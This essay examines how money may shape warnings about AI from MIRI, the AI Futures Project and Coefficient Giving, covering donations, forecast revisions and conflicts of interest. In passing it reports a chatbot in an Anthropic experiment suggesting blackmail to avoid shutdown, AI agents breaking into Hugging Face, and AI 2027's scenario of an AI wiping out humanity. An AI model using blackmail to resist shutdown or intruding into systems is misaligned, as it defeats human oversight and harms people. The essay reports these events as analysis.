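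MIRI also ran no public fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. It planned one for 2024 but dropped the plan because it already had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). Gifts fell every year from 2021 to 2024, although Yudkowsky became much more famous in 2023 by calling for a halt to advanced AI. This is decent evidence that he did not become more alarming to raise money. The evidence would be stronger if MIRI had needed money at the time, but it had $29.6 million in net assets at the end of 2021, enough to risk discouraging donors for a while.

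By late 2025 MIRI expected to have $10 million left, short of its $16 million target, which would cover two years' spending. It sought $6 million in its fundraiser and raised $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, added $1.6 million in matching funds. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy has a stake in Anthropic, gave $10 million.

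The money came a few months after the book, so warning of extinction may bring in money after all. But Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 people who answered the public appeal combined, so his opinion mattered far more to MIRI's finances than those of the book's readers. If he decides that MIRI is wrong or useless, it will struggle to replace him.

### A donor who checked

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spent several years examining the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he didn't think it was a strong opportunity for donors, but he promised to attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more (GiveWell 2010). The next year he questioned Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype and one of the institute's main donors. Tallinn wanted research on automatic "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI, but conceded that it was hard to judge the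 value of such tools so early. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue (GiveWell 2011).

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, criticised the institute's claims about the importance of its work as wrong and badly argued, and said that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. He doubted that its staff were suited to the task. He also thought people might build AI as a tool that answers questions instead of an agent that acts by itself, which would avoid much of the danger. He rejected the argument that the stakes were so high that donors should support the institute even if it had only a tiny chance of being right, since that argument would excuse almost any charity from showing that it was competent.

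Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and replied that its complaints were generally either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour. By the end of the year the institute had sold the Summit and left rationality training to a separate charity. Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called this its biggest shift since the Summit began. Muehlhauser said that many improvements were already under way when the critique appeared, so it can't have prompted all of them.

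Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years from 2020. Before the first grant, it asked technical advisers to assess MIRI's papers, and when it announced the grant it stated strong reservations about the research. It made the larger 2017 grant after a very favourable outside review of a MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

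That kind of check became harder in 2018, when MIRI decided to keep much of its research secret by default in case it helped people build dangerous AI. MIRI's income peaked during this period. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for at least a rough account of what the secret projects had been and what they had cost. A MIRI employee answered that people overrated the role of secrecy and that it wasn't why MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its output and budget, which makes the lack of those lists harder to excuse.

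Karnofsky's worry that the institute might do harm has also persisted. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that warnings about superintelligence convinced rich technologists that someone could build it, and inspired them to start the companies now trying. Thiel met DeepMind's founder at a Singularity Institute event and became the company's first investor, and Tallinn also invested early. Both men funded warnings about AI while they stood to profit from it. If Landau-Taylor is right, MIRI's donors helped create the danger they feared, but this is hard to establish because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the warnings.

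### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Americans distrust AI because of propaganda from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt estimates that a small circle of donors has given more than $1 billion. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest source.

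The $1 billion covers efforts to study and reduce the risk, not just publicity, and the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map range from university laboratories to blogs. MIRI received about $62 million in gifts from 2010 to 2024, roughly 6 percent of the total, and for most of that time its main activity was mathematics that few people read. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

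Sacks's main evidence that donors' money swayed public opinion is a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence of donors' influence. Americans also seem to dislike AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic has an interest in showing that the public still needs persuading, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and unemployment, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

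Sacks has interests of his own, since he has a venture capital firm and has recently started a political fund concerned with AI.

The valid part of the accusation concerns the organisations' independence. Weiss-Blatt calls the network top-down, while Adelstein considers it fragmented and less sinister. Both could be partly right, since donors can favour groups with certain views without coordinating them. But when a hundred organisations share the same few donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded independently.

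### Paying for videos

Some charities now pay video creators to spread their warnings about AI. ControlAI, a British charity that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It paid another creator to collaborate on a video that got 1.6 million views, and it sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, the author Hank Green's science programme, that got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their work during the fellowship was about AI's effects on society.

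YouTube requires creators to label paid promotions, and Green has discussed the ControlAI sponsorship openly. In a statement to the newspaper, he pointed to his unsponsored interviews with people of different views and said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The sponsored episode could still contain good arguments, but a viewer would be mistaken to take its subject as evidence that Green himself is frightened of AI.

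Cain's experiments suggest that viewers who see the label will discount the message too little. The label also applies only to the video that carries it. A creator may come to believe the message and later make unsponsored videos about AI, and viewers may not realise that those videos began with a fellowship or a grant.

Audiences can reward exaggeration without help from charities. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

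### What staff could earn elsewhere

Defenders of MIRI's staff usually argue that anyone who can work for an AI company would make more money there than by warning about AI. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI. A former MIRI intern pointed out that OpenAI was offering $310,000 to $460,000 a year, plus equity, to people who study the dangers of its models. Ten years of Soares's 2024 salary would come to about $2.4 million, and the average Anthropic employee may own several times that in shares.

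At least one person has moved from MIRI to an AI company. Evan Hubinger earned about $150,000 a year at MIRI from 2020 to 2022 and is now a researcher at Anthropic. He has publicly agreed that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence. His career suggests that MIRI's technical staff can find work in industry, and that someone can keep much the same fears after changing employers.

The defence that staff could take jobs at AI companies is weaker for those who write or campaign, because their experience is worth less there. Critics say that Yudkowsky in particular would lose his income if he announced that the danger was small. His supporters answer that a famous writer could earn as much elsewhere, and that MIRI has already survived two complete changes of direction. But MIRI still treated AI as central to humanity's future after both changes, and nobody knows what donors would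 do if Yudkowsky decided that AI wasn't very important. AI companies and the charities that oppose them both gain when people think AI matters enormously, so someone who expects it to be an ordinary technology has less to offer either side's funders.

Selection explains the views of MIRI's staff better than salaries do. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence at 17, before anyone paid him to. Most people who later joined MIRI did so because they already feared superintelligence, and those who stopped fearing it had little reason to stay. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of danger, however honest they are. Working for a cause may also strengthen a belief that people already held, much as taking a side biased the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

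### How much to discount MIRI's warning

MIRI's income comes from donors and depends on whether they believe its claims, not on whether those claims are accurate. Its staff have given up more than most of the forecasters considered so far, although Yudkowsky's recent salary makes it less clear how much he has given up. Independent accountants have audited its finances every year since 2016, and board members recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. These checks protect donors from fraud and self-dealing, but nobody audits MIRI's predictions in a similar way.

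The book's central prediction, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, is also unusually hard to score. It gives no date, and human survival doesn't count against it as long as nobody has built one. MIRI could make its views easier to check by publishing probabilities for what AI systems should do in the next year or two if its theory is right, including results that would lead it to think the danger is smaller.

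For now, MIRI's warning adds little evidence beyond its arguments, because its staff would almost certainly give the same warning whether or not the danger was real. Its claim that a donation will help deserves even more scepticism. MIRI's founders feared superintelligence before they had many donors to please, but every appeal for money depends on the claim that the charity can do something about the danger, and MIRI has already admitted that its first plan didn't work.

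## The AI Futures Project: a nonprofit that publishes dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shares most of MIRI's fears about superintelligence but puts dates on them. It is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. In early 2027 the company builds an AI that writes software better than any person, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and its AI wipes out humanity, and another in which it slows down in time. The authors wrote that they aimed for "predictive accuracy" and that the story was not a recommendation.

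### Who pays for the forecasts

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports MIRI, and from one major individual donor it doesn't name. Manifund's fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*, reports that by September 2025 the fund had given $1.44 million and private donors another $3.05 million. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* says the fund's grant came from Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor and early DeepMind investor.

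The project also runs exercises in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing the US president, China or the head of an AI company. It used to describe itself as funded entirely by donations and grants, so it probably didn't charge for the early exercises.

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a policy on which donations it would refuse or what its staff may invest in, though one would have been useful from the start. Its *About Us* page disclosed that Jonas Vollmer, then its chief operating officer, also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, which is both a charitable foundation and a fund that invests in AI.

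### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. He wrote that he quit after losing confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. According to Futurism, which quoted a report by Vox, anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity.

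Kokotajlo refused. He estimated that the shares were probably at least 85 percent of his family's wealth, and the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts them at about $2 million. After Vox published its report in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman said the company had never used the clause.

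Kokotajlo kept his shares, but refusing to sign was still costly given the risk he thought he was taking. If he saw an even chance of losing $2 million, the expected cost was $1 million, whatever OpenAI did afterwards. Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned, whereas Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that had not yet vested.

His refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and wanted to be free to criticise it. It is much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, since someone who expected it in 2040 could have distrusted the company just as much. It didn't lead to dramatic revelations, partly because he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint in a newspaper article that June was that some employees believed Microsoft had released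 a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

Kokotajlo's sacrifice has since helped the project. Neel Nanda, an AI-safety researcher who made a small donation, wrote on the Manifund page that Kokotajlo's reputation as someone who "tried to walk away from large amounts of money" would help the team get attention. The project soon raised more than twice what he had risked, though the money went to a charity and he could hardly have counted on it when he resigned. It is unclear whether he still owns the OpenAI shares. If he does, he gains when investors expect AGI soon, but would probably lose if governments took his advice and stopped the race.

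### A story with a year in its title

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been a nuisance.

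The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 50 percent after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees a 75 percent chance that AGI will arrive later. The authors added a note about this to the website in November 2025, seven months after publication.

Writing a forecast as a story can also make the predicted events come too early. The authors wrote one period at a time, in order. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 75 percent chance of taking four months and a 25 percent chance of taking a year. If the writer always chooses the likelier outcome, the story lasts 20 months. The average is 30 months, and the chance that no step is delayed is only 24 percent.

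About a million people visited the website, probably more than a chart of probabilities would have attracted. Most of them probably never learned that FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did.

The story has an advantage over a chart because readers can check it sooner. A single year provides little evidence for or against a forecast that spreads the probability of AGI over thirty years, but *AI 2027* contains predictions about company revenue, computing power and Chinese policy for particular months.

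### How the dates have moved

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model in which AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new methods of estimating the date |
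| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | A report on the pace of research at Anthropic |

Eli Lifland is one of the project's lead forecasters. The rows cover different milestones. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's date was for an "intelligence explosion" and Lifland's was for a superhuman coder. The next three rows are for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The last row is for a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace the company's human researchers as well.

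The April 2026 change relied mainly on time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because the latest models impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one.

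In August the AI Futures Project added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. It shouldn't have added much, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. The project admitted that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simple version before choosing his inputs. Few forecasters are this open about the possibility of motivated reasoning in their own work.

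The November change was much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

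Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They concluded that the model was wrong, and they may be right. But such a low estimate from a careful model is also some reason to doubt the measurement, especially since its range is so wide.

### Grades, bounties and bets

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. They were much less generous to themselves than Kurzweil was in grading his own predictions. They could have reported 75 or 84 percent by averaging individual predictions instead of categories, but they thought this was a worse measure.

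By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. The project's graders thought the story had been right about coding in early 2026 and about how far Chinese models would lag. It wrongly predicted that by mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects and the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in an opinion survey.

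Grading also leaves room for judgement. One low score, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how large the effect was at the start. The score is therefore a poor guide to how fast the effect changed afterwards.

The authors invited criticism. Hundreds of people, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, reviewed drafts. The authors offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. They have also published their model online, where readers can change the inputs.

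The AI Futures Project also offered to bet with people who disagreed. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *AI 2027* was willing to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, though it is unclear whether anyone accepted. These sums are good rewards for critics but tiny compared with $4.5 million in donations, so they do little to discourage exaggeration.

The forecasters' earlier records are better evidence. Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which scores many short-range forecasts. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, training runs costing more than $100 million and models that reason step by step. Those predictions were impressive, but OpenAI and later his readers noticed him partly because the predictions came true, and bloggers whose forecasts failed are easy to forget.

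### What critics of the model say

The early forecasts depended heavily on whether time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The blogger titotal criticised this assumption at length in June 2025, and Lifland accepted some of the points and rejected others. By August 2026 the project listed disagreement about the curve among the method's "huge weaknesses" and gave the most weight to programmers' speed instead.

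*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a different objection to the November forecast. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that AI explained less of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

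Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which reached twelvefold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep using the latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up by a factor of only about 1.3 in their work and 1.10 to 1.12 in overall progress, though the true effect is probably somewhat higher.

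If the effects of computing power and AI multiply, these figures give a total of about 1.4. That is well below METR's central estimate of 2 but within its range, so Tadepalli's account is possible but not the most likely. A second argument is that an AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields. This is harder to answer because METR's report contains no evidence about it.

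The authors don't appear to have replied to Tadepalli. They had already warned that people may overstate how much AI helps them. They had also said that their own post was hurried and might contain errors, but that these were very unlikely to change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

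### Does changing a date cost money?

The project has a financial reason to forecast early dates, because donors who expect superintelligence in 2027 have more reason to give now than those who expect it in 2040. It also has a political reason. *AI Futures Project*, a donation page, describes the project's plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the project's November forecast came with a call for a pause. Taking a side could bias the forecasters, as it did the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

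In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, even though it was known for the year 2027 and had good reason not to. Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published median forecasts that differ by more than two years, whereas a campaign would benefit from a single message.

It isn't known whether the December revision reduced donations to the project. The $4.5 million came before it, and the project hasn't published comparable figures since. Nanda donated despite thinking the story's pace was too fast, so at least one donor was funding careful work rather than a particular date. The two main funders matter much more, and outsiders don't know what either would do if the forecast moved to 2040.

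Like MIRI's, the project's income depends on donors believing its claims, but its dates are close enough for donors to notice a mistake before they decide whether to give again. Readers should therefore discount its forecasts less than MIRI's. Suppose the project had a 70 percent chance of predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if one were coming that year, and a 35 percent chance if not. Its prediction should then raise a reader's estimate from 20 percent to 33 percent. A reader who has already taken METR's report into account should raise it less, because the project relied mainly on the same report.

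The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but its authors are campaigning for a slowdown. They could prevent an argument in 2028 over whether a slowdown excuses a wrong forecast by stating now how large it would have to be.

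## Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures: a safety funder with a stake in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn's money supports both MIRI and the AI Futures Project, but the largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic and have since moved their shares to a nonprofit. Many of the organisations that warn about AI companies, or check their work, therefore depend on donors whose charitable wealth probably grows when one of those companies does well.

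### How the money moves

Moskovitz and Tuna set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook. Good Ventures holds the money, and Coefficient investigates causes and recommends grants. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). It expects to give away $2 billion this year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

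Tuna was the unpaid president of both the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving Advisors in 2024, according to Siviq, a website that lists the officers named in tax returns. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists Tuna and Moskovitz as two of the foundation's three directors.

Coefficient now also advises other rich donors, and changed its name partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health in the last few years, and that its website invites interest from people who want to give over $250,000 a year. These donors could eventually make Coefficient less dependent on one couple.

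That hasn't happened yet in AI safety. In October 2025 the organisation published a post asking for more funders. It admitted to holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to correct its blind spots. There appears to be no reliable public figure for its current share. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field, described earlier, also shows Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder.

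### The OpenAI grant and the Amodei family

Open Philanthropy's best-known conflict of interest involved OpenAI. In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this in its public account of the grant. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

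Few funders would have disclosed so much, but readers still couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have got the money without the engagement. Karnofsky had criticised MIRI in 2012 for weak arguments and doubtful competence, so he could be hard on a charity whose fears he partly shared, but he had no family connection to MIRI's leaders.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Daniela, its president, married Karnofsky. When he moved from Open Philanthropy to a think tank in 2024, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* why his wife didn't plan to sell or give away all her equity. He wrote that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company run by his wife whether or not she owned any of it. He called this "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and noted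 that his new job gave him no authority over grants.

Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic early in 2025. He led work on the safety policy it published in February 2026, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down even if others did not. Joe Carlsmith, who chose to accept Anthropic equity, also moved there from Open Philanthropy, as he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on AI and disease.

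Coefficient's former leader now works at a company that Coefficient's grantees are supposed to watch. His wife works there too, and their family fortune is tied to it. Careers like these don't show favouritism, because the field was tiny in 2017 and anyone who knew enough about AI to judge a grant probably knew the people asking for it.

### Where are the Anthropic shares?

Moskovitz and Tuna made the Anthropic investment themselves, not through an Open Philanthropy grant. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, so he could attend board meetings but not vote. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The newspaper put the stake's value at billions of dollars. Their spokesman wouldn't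 name the nonprofit.

In September kevinnbass (2026), a user of the social network X, claimed to have found the Anthropic shares. According to his thread, the Good Ventures Foundation holds them, and their value has risen from $500 million early last year to more than $7.7 billion now, most of the foundation's portfolio. He wants Congress to investigate what he calls the "Anthropic Network".

The tax figures that ProPublica summarises can't confirm this, because they end in June 2024, before the transfer. The foundation then had assets of $7.94 billion. Granted AI, a website for people seeking grants, gives a more recent total of $10.1 billion but no breakdown. If that total counts the Anthropic shares at $500 million, revaluing them at $7.7 billion would make them about 45 percent of the foundation's assets, short of a majority. The $7.7 billion figure is plausible, since the *Times* also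 refers to billions, but so far it comes from only one hostile critic.

The thread also claims that charities funded by Good Ventures depend financially on Anthropic's survival, but the foundation's tax returns show that a collapse at Anthropic would not have put them out of business. The foundation paid out $377 million in the year to June 2024, and even without its Anthropic shares it had enough for about 21 years of grants at that rate.

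The claim becomes stronger as spending grows. At $2 billion a year, $7.94 billion would last about four years, although other donors provide some of what Coefficient now gives away. A charity that hires fifty people because it expects Anthropic's shares to keep rising would suffer if the shares fell.

### Which way the stake pushes

The shares gain value when investors believe that AI will soon be very powerful and that Anthropic will sell a lot of it. The stake therefore gives its owner a reason to welcome forecasts like those in *AI 2027*, but not the slowdown its authors want. It also gives the owner a reason to favour work that makes Anthropic look safe over work that would restrict the company.

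A hypothetical grant shows how large this effect could be. A campaign asks for $5 million and would raise the chance of a long pause in AI development by one percentage point. A pause would cut Anthropic's share price by 30 percent. For a funder that owns $7.7 billion of the shares, the expected loss is about $23 million, more than four times the grant itself, which brings the total cost of the campaign to about $28 million. The funder should refuse if it cares only about having money to give away, but might still think the campaign worth funding if it cares about preventing a catastrophe.

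A safety funder also has a respectable reason to own AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise, and the funder will have more to spend when the danger is greatest. If progress stalls, the funder loses money but also needs less of it. Aschenbrenner's joke about his hedge fund relies on the same idea. But the shares also rise when Anthropic takes safety shortcuts without suffering for it, and the funder then profits from behaviour it exists to prevent.

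Moskovitz's own statements run against the financial interest that the stake creates. On the day Anthropic went public, the *Times* quoted him as saying that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Someone who wanted the highest price for the shares would have said this on another day or not at all.

The statement is good evidence that he isn't promoting the stock. It would be stronger evidence if he had had more to lose by speaking. He had already given up the personal profit, one investor's opinion was unlikely to move a $1.5 trillion company, and the remark distanced him somewhat from a firm that many of his grantees distrust. He also asked everybody to slow down at once, which would let Anthropic keep its position relative to its competitors. Still, a real slowdown would hurt a company whose valuation depends on rapid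 growth, and the nonprofit that owns the shares would have less to give.

### Do grantees keep quiet about Anthropic?

Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million last winter, making him its largest current donor. If charities feared losing money for criticising Anthropic, MIRI should be among the most careful. Yet in November its president, Nate Soares, signed the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Either Soares didn't expect MIRI to lose the money, or he thought signing was worth the loss.

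Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Its article on Anthropic's donors disclosed this and described how money from Anthropic's staff might weaken the groups that oversee the company. It also printed an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient won't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

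These examples show that some grantees do speak out. They can't show how many others have softened a report or dropped a project, because grantees don't announce such decisions. MIRI has other donors and a founder famous for bluntness. A research group with six employees and one grant might reasonably be more cautious.

Elmore's complaint raises another possibility, that Coefficient doesn't fund the groups most likely to attack Anthropic and so has no need to frighten anyone. This would be a selection effect, as in the earlier example of twenty researchers. PauseAI US wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, which would reduce the value of Anthropic's shares far more than better safety tests would.

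But so does MIRI, and it got $10 million. Coefficient could also have turned PauseAI US down because it thought street protests were ineffective, or because they would embarrass its donors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, offers some support for the second explanation. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's view that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could do. A donor who avoids controversy would refuse some of the same groups as one protecting an investment.

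It is impossible to tell from a single refusal which of these motives was behind it. A better test would take many applications of similar quality and compare how often funding went to groups that want binding limits on AI companies and how often it went to groups that help the companies manage risk. Outsiders would need to see the rejected applications, which funders seldom publish.

Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 raises a different problem. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. Coefficient, whose main donors had backed Anthropic early, was therefore providing much of the funding for an organisation investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A report critical of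 OpenAI would have served those donors' financial interest in Anthropic.

OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, which suggests that it expected fair treatment or had few alternatives. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", because governments have had trouble keeping staff and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Berger has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name another funder who was offering $36 million for this kind of work.

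### The rules for staff

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might matter, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers.

The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict. In mild cases it tells the people who approve the grant. In more serious ones it can bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the case. The choice depends partly on whether someone else can do the review, so an employee with rare expertise may stay involved despite a conflict that would exclude a colleague.

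Staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they become observers instead. They may not trade shares of companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information. The public summary includes no requirement that staff sell restricted shares they already own, and the trading ban could prevent an employee from selling shares that bias them.

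These safeguards are stronger than anything MIRI or the AI Futures Project has published about its staff, but the public can't see whether the rules are applied.

Open Philanthropy used to disclose personal relationships in its public descriptions of grants. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it generally stopped in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It did so because its view of which information was important to share had changed, and to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. Employees still have to tell the people who approve a grant about such relationships.

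Privacy is a fair concern, since a young researcher may not want past romantic relationships made public, and Cain's experiments give some reason to doubt that readers would use the information well. But in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, people who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one. Publication also lets outsiders notice patterns, such as repeated grants to one investigator's friends. Coefficient could get much of that benefit without naming anybody by publishing each year how many grants involved a serious conflict and how often the investigator stepped aside.

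### What the rules leave out

The policy applies to Coefficient's "team members". An employee who accepts a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee has to report it, but the public summary does not mention donors who put an investment now worth billions into a nonprofit. The summary also does not make clear whether Tuna counts as a team member, though she is president of Coefficient's advisory company and a director of the foundation that supplies most of its money.

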